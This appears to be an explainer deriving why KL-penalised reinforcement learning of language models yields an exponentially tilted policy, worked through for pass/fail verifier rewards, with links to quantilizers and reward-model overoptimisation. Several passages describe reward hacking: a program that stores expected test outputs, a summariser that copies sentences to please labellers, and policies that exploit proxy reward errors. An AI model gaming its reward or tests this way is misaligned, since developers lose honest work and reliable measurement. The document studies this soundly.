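# Exponential tilting with pass/fail and other bounded rewards

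## Why does training with a KL penalty lead to exponential tilting?

Exponential tilting reweights a probability distribution by a score. It multiplies the probability of each outcome by e^(λ × score), where λ is a positive constant, then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. This shifts probability from low-scoring outcomes to high-scoring ones, and a larger λ makes the shift stronger. Exponential tilting arises in language model training because one widely used objective, reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, is maximized exactly by a tilted version of the starting model.

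A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, some procedure scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the model in training the policy. In earlier work, the score usually came from a reward model, a second neural network fitted to people's judgements of which response is better. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open recipe for the later stages of language-model training, introduced the name.

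One of the tasks in *Tulu 3* was GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. The model writes out its reasoning, and a script extracts the last number in the response. The response earns a fixed reward if that number equals the stored answer and nothing otherwise, regardless of the reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the same arrangement for programming problems, using a compiler and predefined test cases. Training on rule-based rewards of this kind raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%, averaged over single attempts.

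The verifier is the automatic check, which in the simplest case returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The base model is the model before reinforcement learning, whatever training it has already had.

Training optimises the verifier's verdict as its reward, which can differ from the true reward, meaning what the developers want. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives weak test cases as the standard example. If the tests for a sorting function try only three lists, a program that stores the three expected outputs will pass without sorting anything. This problem predates RLVR. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, and their labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time. The model was mostly copying whole sentences from the post. The researchers concluded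 that labellers had probably used copying as a quick test of accuracy, so the judgements did not measure the quality the researchers wanted.

Benchmark accuracy can be measured by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent responses to a problem is correct. If each response is correct with probability 0.1, pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

### The optimum, step by step

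The penalty for leaving the base model uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single prompt, with π(y) the policy's probability of response y and base(y) the base model's,

KL(π ‖ base) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / base(y) ),

where the sum runs over all responses and the logarithm is natural, which makes the unit the nat. In words, it is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities over responses that the policy itself writes. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. A policy that drops half of the base model's probability mass and doubles the rest has a divergence of log 2, about 0.69 nats. To estimate it, Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of his course on post-training, samples from the policy, scores the sampled text under both models and subtracts. Because a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, many implementations charge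 the penalty token by token and add the reward at the end, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

Training then aims to maximise expected reward minus β times this divergence, where the coefficient β > 0 sets the price of moving:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / base(y) ).

Three lines of algebra give the maximiser. First write the reward as a logarithm, r(y) = β log e^(r(y)/β), and merge the two sums:

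J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / (base(y) e^(r(y)/β)) ).

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the quantities base(y) e^(r(y)/β) do not add up to one. Call their sum Z and divide by it, which defines a proper distribution:

tilted(y) = base(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substitute Z × tilted(y) for the denominator. The factor Z comes out of the logarithm as a constant, because the policy's probabilities add up to one:

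J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ tilted).

The policy appears only in the last term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments coincide, so J reaches its maximum, β log Z, only at π = tilted. (Both properties of KL follow from setting u = tilted(y)/π(y) in the inequality log u ≤ u − 1, which is an equality only at u = 1, and averaging over the policy.) The KL divergence in the original objective measures how far the policy has moved from the base model, while the one in the last line measures how far the policy is from the optimum.

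We call λ = 1/β the tilt strength, so a smaller penalty coefficient β means a larger λ. The tilted policy is proportional to base(y) e^(λ r(y)). The odds between any two responses are their odds under the base model times e^(λ × the difference in reward), so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the policy.

Here is a case small enough to check by hand, with four possible responses and rewards from 0 to 3.

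| Response | Reward | Base model | Tilted, λ = 1 | Tilted, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.400 | 0.085 | 0.007 |
| B | 1 | 0.300 | 0.173 | 0.041 |
| C | 2 | 0.200 | 0.314 | 0.203 |
| D | 3 | 0.100 | 0.427 | 0.749 |
| Expected reward | | 1.00 | 2.08 | 2.69 |
| KL from base (nats) | | 0 | 0.54 | 1.40 |

At λ = 1 the multipliers are 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09. Multiplying them by the base probabilities gives 0.400, 0.815, 1.478 and 2.009, which sum to Z = 4.70, and dividing by Z gives the fourth column. The tilted policy's objective is 2.08 − 0.54, or 1.55 when computed from unrounded values, which equals log Z as expected. Always answering D would get the top reward of 3, but the divergence of log 10 = 2.30 nats would reduce the objective to 0.70. The base model's objective is 1.00, so the tilted policy does better than either alternative.

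### Where the formula came from

The objective predates its use on language models. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) traces it to work on optimal control by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007. In this field, called KL control, an agent maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from a prior way of behaving. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) brought the idea to sequence models in *Sequence Tutor*. They trained a recurrent network on existing melodies, froze a copy as the prior, and used reinforcement learning to reward a second copy for obeying rules of music theory. They did the same with text strings that encode molecules. They worried that hand-written rewards are incomplete, so they used the prior to preserve what the network had learned from data.

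Ziegler and colleagues extended the penalty to a pretrained language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and stated that the tilted policy is the optimum. They used the penalty to keep the policy varied, to keep it near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores could be trusted, and to keep the text coherent when labellers were judging only its style.

The tilted policy is commonly interpreted as a Bayesian posterior. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the base model as the prior over responses and e^(r(y)/β) as the evidence. They argue that without the penalty, a policy that maximises reward puts all its probability on the top-scoring response or responses, however varied the base model was, even when the reward perfectly measures what people want. With the penalty, the training target is a whole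 distribution. They also distinguish two easily confused failures. The target may be wrong, or training may not reach it.

Their derivation treats e^(r(y)) as a probability, so r(y) must never exceed zero. Any reward with an upper limit can meet this condition after a shift, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the tilted policy. A pass/fail reward, for example, becomes 0 for a pass and −1 for a fail. The evidence then has likelihood 1 for a passing response and e^(−λ) for a failing one.

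The mathematics is settled. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) reproduces the proof as a known result, and Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, cite the tilted policy as the standard closed-form solution. The proof does not establish how well this solution describes a model trained in practice.

### What the formula assumes

Applying the formula to a trained model involves two idealisations. The first is that the policy can represent any distribution over responses. A real policy is a network with a fixed architecture, and the same weights serve every prompt, so the optimum for one prompt may be incompatible with the optimum for another. Korbak and colleagues point out that the posterior may lie outside what such a network can express, while Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, explicitly assumes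 that it does not before analysing a training algorithm. Even when the policy is restricted, Dymetman shows that maximising J over any limited set of policies is the same as finding the member of that set with the smallest KL(π ‖ tilted), though that member may still differ considerably from the target.

The second idealisation is exact optimisation, whereas real training takes a finite number of noisy steps. Ziegler and colleagues measured the shortfall in a small experiment with a known reward function. They estimated the optimum by drawing many continuations from the base model and reweighting them by e^(r/β), then compared it with the result from a 124-million-parameter policy. After two million training continuations, the policy was still well short of the best reward available at its KL divergence, but longer training closed most of the gap. They could make the comparison only at modest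 divergences, because at larger ones the high-reward continuations were too rare to sample from the base model.

The coefficients in published recipes give some reason to take both idealisations seriously. *Tulu 3* uses a reward of 10 for a correct answer, and its final 8-billion-parameter model used β = 0.05. This is equivalent to a reward of 1 with β = 0.005, so λ = 200, and the exact optimum would multiply the odds of passing by e^200, or roughly 10^87. That policy would practically never fail on any problem that the base model solves even once in a billion attempts.

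The formula also requires a penalty relative to a fixed base model. *DeepSeek-R1* set β to 0.001 but replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Exact tilts compound (two successive tilts of strength λ equal one of strength 2λ), so repeated replacement allows the policy to move much further than the same β would with a fixed reference. Other recipes have no penalty. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of RLVR with noisy verifiers, set β to zero in its coding experiments, and Lambert reports that the recent GLM-5 and Kimi recipes also omit a penalty to a reference model. He notes that training is equivalent to approaching the tilted policy only with the penalty.

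### Rewards with a ceiling

The derivation works for any reward values as long as Z is finite, but the effect of raising λ depends heavily on those values. In the experiment just described, the reward was a classifier's log-odds that a text is positive, which have no upper limit. Ziegler and colleagues found that reward kept rising as their policies moved further from the base model. Tilting predicts this, because raising λ always shifts probability from lower-scoring responses to higher-scoring ones, and this can continue as long as the base model gives some probability to a better response. (A length limit makes the number of possible responses finite, so a best one exists, but it can be so rare that training never comes near it.) With an unbounded reward, the problem can also have no solution. If the base model's probability of high scores falls more slowly than e^(λ × score) grows, Z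 is infinite and there is no tilted policy, which is why Dymetman states the theorem for rewards with an upper bound.

With a pass/fail reward, every passing response gets the maximum score of 1, and usually many responses pass. Dymetman points out that reward maximisation without a penalty therefore can't distinguish a policy that always repeats one passing response from one that keeps the base model's full variety of passing responses, because both score the same. Under tilting, a larger λ takes more probability away from failing responses. Since no response scores higher than a pass, the tilted policy approaches a fixed limit as λ grows, which is the base model conditioned on passing.

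## What does tilting do when the reward is only 0 or 1?

With a pass/fail reward, the multiplier e^(λ × reward) is e^λ for every response that passes and 1 for every response that fails. How often the tilted policy passes on a given prompt therefore depends only on λ and the base pass probability p, the chance that a single response from the base model passes the verifier.

### The pass rate

Before renormalising, the passing responses have a total weight of p·e^λ and the failing responses keep their weight of 1 − p. The total is Z = 1 − p + p·e^λ, so the tilted policy's pass rate is

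μ = p·e^λ / (1 − p + p·e^λ).

The failure rate is 1 − μ = (1 − p)/Z. Dividing the pass rate by it removes Z:

μ/(1 − μ) = e^λ × p/(1 − p).

Tilting multiplies the odds of passing by e^λ, so it adds λ to the log-odds, whatever p is. In the Bayesian reading from the last section, this is Bayes' rule in log-odds form. *Beyond the Last Loop* (2026) derives the same formula for the pass rate with a teacher model in place of the base model, which works because the algebra holds for any fixed reference distribution.

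| λ | e^λ | μ if p = 0.5 | μ if p = 0.1 | μ if p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.731 | 0.232 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.881 | 0.451 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.953 | 0.691 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 148 | 0.993 | 0.943 | 0.129 |
| 7 | 1,097 | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.523 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 0.99995 | 0.9996 | 0.957 |

All three columns follow the same S-shaped curve from different starting points. A prompt with p = 0.001 starts at log-odds of −6.9, so it needs λ = 6.9 to reach a 50% pass rate. While p·e^λ is small, tilting multiplies the pass rate by almost e^λ (from 0.001 to 0.0073 at λ = 2). The growth slows as μ approaches 1. If p is 0, every response has the same reward, so tilting does nothing at any λ.

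Some recipes give a negative reward for failure. Tilting changes the odds of success by a factor that depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of +1 and −1 shift the log-odds twice as far as rewards of 1 and 0 with the same β. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the normaliser for any two reward values and notes that an estimate of the success rate is enough to estimate it, so we can just count passes among samples from the base model. With a general reward, we would have to average e^(λr) over those samples, and a few rare high-scoring responses can dominate that average.

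### Responses with the same verdict keep their odds

Take two responses y and y′ that both pass. Their tilted probabilities are base(y)·e^λ/Z and base(y′)·e^λ/Z, and in the ratio both e^λ and Z cancel:

tilted(y)/tilted(y′) = base(y)/base(y′).

If both fail, the multiplier is 1 instead of e^λ and cancels in the same way. So tilting moves probability between the passing and failing groups, but any two responses with the same verdict keep their base-model odds relative to each other at every λ.

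We can see this in the four-response example from the last section by replacing its rewards of 0 to 3 with a verifier that passes only C and D, which makes p = 0.3.

| Response | Verdict | Base model | Tilted, λ = 2 | Tilted, λ = 5 | Limit as λ grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fail | 0.400 | 0.137 | 0.009 | 0 |
| B | fail | 0.300 | 0.103 | 0.007 | 0 |
| C | pass | 0.200 | 0.507 | 0.656 | 0.667 |
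| D | pass | 0.100 | 0.253 | 0.328 | 0.333 |

C is twice as likely as D in every column. With the graded rewards, D was 3.7 times as likely as C at λ = 2, because it scored one point higher. A pass/fail verifier gives both answers the same reward even though D is better, so tilting doesn't change their relative probabilities from the base model.

Another way to write the result is as a mixture:

tilted(y) = μ × base(y | pass) + (1 − μ) × base(y | fail).

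The two conditional distributions stay the same as in the base model, and only the mixing weight μ depends on λ. A model's average behaviour can therefore change simply because its pass rate does. Suppose that on some prompt the base model's passing responses average 400 tokens, its failing responses average 900, and p = 0.1. The overall average is 850 tokens. Tilting to a pass rate of 0.9 lowers it to 450, even though the tilt weights all passing responses equally, whatever their length, and they still average 400. An exact tilt can't change an average taken over the passing responses alone.

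Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, describe RLVR at its exact optimum as a filter for this reason, and they credit the result to earlier work. They add that, whether or not training reaches the optimum, the odds within each group stay the same under any procedure that repeatedly multiplies each response's probability by a function of its verdict and then renormalises. They also warn that the result holds for each prompt separately. If we pool the passing responses from many prompts, the composition of the pool can drift even under an exact tilt, because tilting raises the pass rate by a larger factor on hard prompts than on easy ones, so hard prompts supply a growing share. The result also applies to incorrect responses that the verifier passes by mistake, and their consequences are covered in a later section.

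There is a second proof, which explains why the odds stay fixed. If a policy π has pass rate μ, its probability for a passing response is μ × π(y | pass), and the base model's is p × base(y | pass). The log-ratio of the two is log(μ/p) plus the log-ratio of the conditional probabilities. Doing the same for failing responses and averaging over the policy splits the KL divergence into parts:

KL(π ‖ base) = μ log(μ/p) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − p)) + μ × KL(passing) + (1 − μ) × KL(failing).

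Here KL(passing) measures how much the policy and the base model differ in how they spread probability over passing responses, and KL(failing) does the same for failing ones. The expected reward is μ, so moving away from the base model's relative probabilities within either group increases the penalty without increasing the reward. The optimal policy therefore keeps those relative probabilities unchanged.

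This argument would work for some other penalties too. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same kind of split to the reversed penalty, KL(base ‖ π). The odds within each group again stay fixed, but the pass rate is no longer the exponential one. It becomes

μ = (1 − β + √((1 − β)² + 4βp)) / 2.

For p = 0.1 and β = 0.23, this gives a pass rate of 0.80, compared with 0.90 under the usual penalty. The odds within each group stay fixed because the reward is constant there, and the exponential form determines only how much probability moves between the groups.

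### The filtered model

As λ grows, the tilted policy approaches a limit. Dividing the numerator and denominator by e^λ, the probability of a passing response is

base(y) / (p + (1 − p)·e^(−λ)),

which tends to base(y)/p, while the probability of every failing response tends to 0. The limit is the base model conditioned on passing, which we call the filtered model. If p is positive, anyone with the base model and the verifier can sample from it by drawing responses until one passes, which takes 1/p draws on average: 10 draws for p = 0.1 and 1,000 for p = 0.001.

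Many other distributions also pass every time. Always answering C is one, and so is any mixture of C and D. What distinguishes the filtered model is that it is the closest of them all to the base model. Dymetman proves this in a few lines. Let q be any distribution that always passes. For every response that q can produce, base(y) = p × filtered(y), so

KL(q ‖ base) = Σ q(y) log( q(y) / (p × filtered(y)) ) = KL(q ‖ filtered) + log(1/p).

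The term log(1/p) is the same for every q, and KL(q ‖ filtered) is zero only when q is the filtered model. In the example, the filtered model's divergence from the base model is log(1/0.3) = 1.20 nats, compared with 1.61 for always answering C and 2.30 for always answering D. (The minimum, log(1/p), is also the ceiling on how far tilting can move the policy, which the next section takes up.)

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) use the filtered model as the explicit target for training a model to write proofs in Lean, a proof assistant that checks them automatically. They argue that variety is useful there because a hard theorem may require a proof that the base model rarely writes, and the filtered model keeps every such proof at its original odds relative to other correct proofs.

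Without a penalty, every always-passing distribution scores exactly 1. With any positive β, however small, the filtered model scores highest among them, so the limit of small penalties has a definite answer. But its advantage shrinks in proportion to β. In the example, the filtered model outscores always answering D by β × (2.30 − 1.20), or about 1.1β. With β = 0.1 that is 0.11, the same as 11 percentage points of pass rate. With β = 0.001 it is only 0.0011, so always answering D scores higher than a policy that has the filtered model's mix of passing answers but fails twice in a thousand attempts.

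The exact optimum still has the full variety at β = 0.001 and almost never fails. But an optimiser that can't reach it has very little incentive to keep variety if dropping it slightly raises the pass rate. Dymetman notes that if we measure the same comparison by KL divergence to the tilted policy, the gap stays at 1.1 nats instead of vanishing. This divergence is the shortfall in the objective divided by β, so using it as the measure doesn't make the reward signal any stronger.

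### Close in one direction, infinitely far in the other

How close does the tilted policy get to the filtered model? Measured from the filtered model, the divergence is

KL(filtered ‖ tilted) = log(1 + ((1 − p)/p)·e^(−λ)),

which goes to zero as λ grows. The expression inside the logarithm equals 1/μ, so the divergence is simply −log μ: about 0.105 nats at a pass rate of 0.9 and 0.001 at 0.999. Kruszewski and colleagues had already proved that the probabilities converge. Dymetman added the convergence in KL divergence, which he believes is new.

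In the other direction, KL(tilted ‖ filtered) is infinite at every finite λ. It averages log(tilted(y)/filtered(y)) over the tilted policy's responses. Some of those responses fail, and the filtered model gives them probability zero, so their log-ratio is infinite. The KL is therefore infinite even if the tilted policy fails only once in a billion attempts.

The two policies can behave almost identically even though the KL divergence is infinite. The largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event is 1 − μ, so at a pass rate of 0.999 a user could hardly tell them apart. The infinity does matter when choosing a training objective. As the last section showed, training with a KL penalty amounts to minimising KL(π ‖ tilted). Minimising KL(π ‖ filtered) instead would avoid the choice of λ, but a standard language model gives every response some positive probability, so this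 objective is infinite for every policy the model can represent and can't rank them. The opposite direction, KL(filtered ‖ π), is usable because it averages over passing responses only. Minimising it is a different training method, which penalises a policy for giving low probability to passing responses that the base model would give.

### How much more likely can a response become?

From the mixture formula, tilting multiplies the probability of every passing response by the same factor, μ/p, and the probability of every failing response by (1 − μ)/(1 − p), which is at most 1. The factor for passing responses has two upper limits. It can't exceed 1/p, because μ is at most 1. It also equals e^λ/Z, and Z is at least 1, so it can't exceed e^λ. An event is just a set of responses, so adding up their probabilities gives a bound for any event at all:

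tilted(event) ≤ min(e^λ, 1/p) × base(event).

The limit e^λ is tighter until λ reaches log(1/p), after which 1/p is tighter. The tighter limit is never more than twice the actual factor for a passing response. With p = 0.1, for example, the actual factor is 4.5 at λ = 2, where the tighter limit is 7.4, and 9.4 at λ = 5, where the tighter limit is 10.

Suppose one base-model response in a million is harmful but passes the verifier. If the base model's pass rate is p = 0.1, no amount of tilting can make that response more common than one in 100,000. At p = 0.001 the limit rises to one in a thousand, so the limit is weakest on hard prompts. An unbounded reward sets no such limit. If a response has a base probability of one in a billion and scores 30 points above everything else, then at λ = 1 its weight relative to the other responses grows by a factor of e^30, about 10^13, and it takes almost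 all of the probability.

In a paper for a 2016 workshop, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proved a similar guarantee for an agent she called a quantilizer. An agent that maximises a utility function can do great damage if the function leaves out something its operators care about. A quantilizer instead picks a random action from the top fraction q of a base distribution, ranked by expected utility. The base distribution might weight actions by how likely a human is to take them. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the expected harm is also at most 1/q times as large. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the limit as 10 times for a quantilizer that samples from the top 10% and 100 times for one that samples from the top 1%.

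For a pass/fail reward, tilting and quantilizing give the same policies. Suppose a quantilizer ranks passing responses above failing ones and keeps the top fraction q = p/μ of the base distribution. Passing responses make up p/q = μ of that fraction, and failing ones fill the rest. If the failing responses are chosen in proportion to their base probabilities, the result is the mixture μ × base(y | pass) + (1 − μ) × base(y | fail). Every tilted policy with positive λ is therefore a quantilizer with q = p/μ, and the filtered model is the case q = p. With more than two reward values, the two methods differ because a quantilizer treats all responses above its cutoff alike, while tilting still favours higher scores among them.

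Taylor's other results then also apply. Ryan Carey's essay *when to use quantilization* restates one of them, that the quantilizer has the highest expected utility of all strategies that raise no action's probability by more than a given factor. For pass/fail rewards, this is because the pass rate can't exceed t × p if no response becomes more than t times as likely, and the tilted policy with μ = t × p reaches that value.

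The guarantee only limits harm to a multiple of what the base model would already do, so it helps little if the base model does a lot of harm. According to MIRI's announcement, quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. This is because the bound multiplies across independent prompts. With p = 0.1 on each of three such prompts, a harmful combination of three responses can become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely.

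A reader of Carey's essay asked whether it suggests pass/fail grading as a way to avoid Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people optimise for it. The reader's example was teachers paid by their students' test scores. Under an exact tilt, pass/fail grading does avoid the problem, but only in the limited sense of the bound above. A reply on the same page points out that all the teachers might exploit the test as far as they can, so that nothing limits the gaming in the distribution from which one selects. For language models, the bound likewise depends on a base model that stays fixed. It also covers only policies that are exact tilts. Always answering D in the example passes every time but makes D 10 times as likely, when the limit is 1/0.3, or about 3.3. A trained model that raises any response's probability by more than a factor of 1/p is therefore not an exact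 tilt.

### One β, many pass rates

Solving the log-odds rule for λ gives the tilt strength that a target pass rate requires:

λ = log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − p)/p).

Reaching μ = 0.9 requires λ = 4.4 (β = 0.23) if p = 0.1, λ = 2.2 (β = 0.46) if p = 0.5, and λ = 0 (infinite β) if p = 0.9, where the base model is already at the target. Training with a single β therefore gives different target pass rates for prompts with different p. At λ = 2.2, the target is 0.99 for p = 0.9, 0.9 for p = 0.5, 0.5 for p = 0.1, and less than 0.01 for p = 0.001.

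Dymetman concludes that the pass rate is a more meaningful setting than β. Two experiments with the same β but different base models have different target pass rates, so a difference in their results could come from the training or from the base model. He proposes choosing μ, estimating p by running the verifier on a batch of base-model responses, and computing β from the two. This is easiest for prompts of moderate difficulty. With p = 0.001, a batch of 16 responses contains no passes 98% of the time, and an estimate of p = 0 leaves the required λ undefined.

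One argument for keeping the same β on every prompt is that it gives the highest average pass rate for a given average divergence. At the optimum, β is the pass rate gained per extra nat of divergence, so with one β no prompt would gain more than another from a little extra divergence. Setting β separately so that each prompt reaches a pass rate of 0.9 would use much more of the divergence on hard prompts. The better choice depends on whether the developer wants the most passes overall or a minimum pass rate on each prompt.

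In the exact formula, the choice matters only for prompts where λ is comparable to log((1 − p)/p). Even for a prompt that the base model passes once in a million attempts, this logarithm is only 13.8, far below the λ of 200 in the *Tulu 3* recipe.

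## How far can the policy move, and what shape is the reward curve?

The last section split a policy's KL divergence from the base model into a term that depends only on the pass rate and two terms that measure changes within the passing and failing groups. An exact tilt changes nothing within the groups, so for the tilted policy only the first term remains:

KL(tilted ‖ base) = μ log(μ/p) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − p)).

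This is the KL divergence between two coin flips, one that lands heads with probability μ and one with probability p, so we call it the coin-flip KL. The formula depends only on whether a response passes, even if the response is thousands of tokens long.

### The ceiling

The coin-flip KL is zero at μ = p and grows as tilting raises μ. As μ approaches 1, the first term approaches log(1/p) and the second approaches 0. Tilting therefore can't move the policy more than log(1/p) nats from the base model, and Dymetman points out that no finite λ reaches that limit.

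| Base pass probability p | KL at μ = 0.5 | KL at μ = 0.9 | KL at μ = 0.99 | Ceiling, nats | Ceiling, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 1.76 | 2.22 | 2.30 | 3.3 |
| 0.001 | 2.76 | 5.89 | 6.78 | 6.91 | 10.0 |
| 10^−6 | 6.21 | 12.11 | 13.62 | 13.82 | 19.9 |

In information theory, log(1/p) is the amount of information we gain when we learn that an event of probability p has happened. If the base model passes half the time, learning that a response passed gives us one bit. If it passes once in a million attempts, we gain about twenty bits. The filtered model is the base model conditioned only on the response passing, so its distance from the base model equals the information we gain from learning that the response passed.

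Other policies can move much further from the base model. Suppose the base model writes a particular correct solution of 500 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.3 per token. A policy that always writes that solution is 150 nats from the base model. If the base model's pass rate is p = 0.1, the filtered model passes just as reliably at 2.30 nats. The other 147.7 nats come from always choosing one particular correct solution, which does not increase the pass rate.

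### Reward against KL divergence

We can now plot the pass rate against the KL divergence. The resulting curve is a frontier, because maximising expected reward within a fixed KL budget also leads to a tilted policy, as Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, show with a standard Lagrangian argument. No policy with the same divergence passes more often. For p = 0.1 the curve runs through these points:

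| λ | Pass rate μ | KL (nats) | Slope (pass rate per nat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0 | infinite |
| 1 | 0.232 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.451 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.691 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 4.39 | 0.900 | 1.76 | 0.23 |
| 7 | 0.992 | 2.24 | 0.14 |
| Limit | 1 | 2.30 | 0 |

Differentiating the coin-flip KL with respect to μ gives log(μ/p) − log((1 − μ)/(1 − p)). This is the increase in the log-odds of passing, which equals λ, so the slope of pass rate against KL is 1/λ, which shrinks as λ grows. In the table, the first 0.41 nats raise the pass rate by 35 percentage points, and the next 1.35 nats raise it by another 45.

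Near the start, the curve follows a square root. Expanding the coin-flip KL around μ = p gives KL ≈ (μ − p)²/(2p(1 − p)), and therefore

gain in pass rate ≈ √(2p(1 − p) × KL).

While λ is well below 1, quadrupling the divergence approximately doubles the gain in expected reward. On a hard prompt, λ leaves this range after very little divergence. With p = 0.001, λ reaches 1 at a divergence of 0.001 nats, when the pass rate has grown only from 0.1% to 0.27%.

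*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes that the improvement in expected true reward is at most on the order of √KL. For any reward between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality gives an explicit limit of √(KL/2). At p = 0.5 this limit equals the approximation above, but it is of little use at large KL. At 2.30 nats it allows a gain of 1.07, and a pass rate can't rise by more than 1.

On hard prompts the middle of the curve is almost straight. To see why, rewrite the coin-flip KL as

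μ log(1/p) + (1 − μ) log(1/(1 − p)) − h(μ),

where h(μ) is the entropy of a coin with bias μ, which never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. When p is tiny the second term is negligible. The divergence is then μ log(1/p), a straight line in μ, minus a correction of at most 0.69 nats. For p = 10^−6 the line has a slope of 1/13.8 = 0.072 in pass rate per nat, and the true slope falls only from 0.086 at μ = 0.1 to 0.062 at μ = 0.9. Ten percentage points of pass rate cost about 1.4 nats almost anywhere in that range.

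The slope falls to zero as the pass rate approaches 1, but slowly. With p = 0.1, it is still 0.15 at a pass rate of 0.99 and 0.11 at 0.999, so the curve, drawn to scale, seems to meet the top of the graph at an angle. Beyond log(1/p) nats the frontier is horizontal, because a policy that always passes can move further but its reward can't increase.

### A reward without a ceiling

Suppose instead that the base model's responses have normally distributed scores with standard deviation σ. Tilting then raises the mean score by λσ² and leaves the spread unchanged, at a divergence of λ²σ²/2. Eliminating λ gives

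gain = σ√(2 × KL).

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that no policy can gain more than σ√(2·KL) when the true rewards are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ. A pass/fail reward has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)), and its gain approximately follows the same formula when the KL divergence is small. With p = 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.3. At 1.76 nats, the pass/fail reward has gained 0.80, while a Gaussian reward with the same standard deviation has gained only 0.56. The pass/fail gain cannot exceed 0.90. The Gaussian gain reaches that level at 4.5 nats and 1.34 at 10 nats, and it keeps growing without limit.

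The pass/fail reward leads early because high-scoring responses are more common than under a Gaussian. With p = 0.1, one response in ten passes, and a passing response scores three standard deviations above the mean. Under a Gaussian, only about one in 740 scores that high. At p = 0.5, a passing response is just one standard deviation above the mean, and the Gaussian reward leads from the start.

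Curves of reward against KL divergence first drew wide attention in work on reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judges and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, then optimised a policy against the proxies. Under reinforcement learning, the gold reward fitted d(a − b log d), where d is √KL and a and b are constants for a given proxy. They also tested best-of-n, which draws n responses and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Its gold reward fitted d(a − bd), a formula they chose using runs with a KL of up to 6 nats and then tested at 10 nats.

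Both formulas rise and then fall, because policies far from the base model exploit errors in the proxy. The proxy's own score kept growing, eventually roughly in proportion to √KL, as a Gaussian reward would, but Gao and colleagues couldn't find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. They warn that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. An exact tilt starts with a finite slope in d, equal to √2 times the standard deviation of the reward.

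*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended these results to methods that train on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods' win rates as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic in KL.

In Aouad and colleagues' model, the achievable gain grows like √min(log M, KL), where M is the number of preference comparisons used to train the proxy, so divergence beyond about log M adds no gain. They tested the dependence on M with up to 300,000 comparisons, using both best-of-n and exponential tilting over 8,192 sampled responses per prompt. The best gold reward followed √(log M) closely, though a fit to log M was nearly as good and slightly better in one noisy setting. As with the pass/fail ceiling, the information available about the reward limits how much movement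 is useful. Here the limit comes from the training data, whereas the pass/fail ceiling exists even if the verifier never makes a mistake.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied the rise and fall itself. They proved that under best-of-n or exponential tilting the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. Their analysis assumes that proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whereas pass/fail scores take only two values. In the pass/fail case the answer is simpler. The mix of responses within each group stays fixed, so the average true reward is a straight-line function of μ. On a single prompt, an exact tilt can raise it or lower it but can't do one and then the other. (A later section applies this to faulty verifiers.)

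### Reward against tilt strength

The pass rate follows the S-shaped logistic curve from the last section as λ increases. Half the responses pass at the curve's centre, λ = log((1 − p)/p), which is 0, 2.2, 6.9 and 13.8 for the four values of p in the first table. Raising the pass rate from 10% to 90% requires increasing λ by 2 log 9, or about 4.4, on any prompt.

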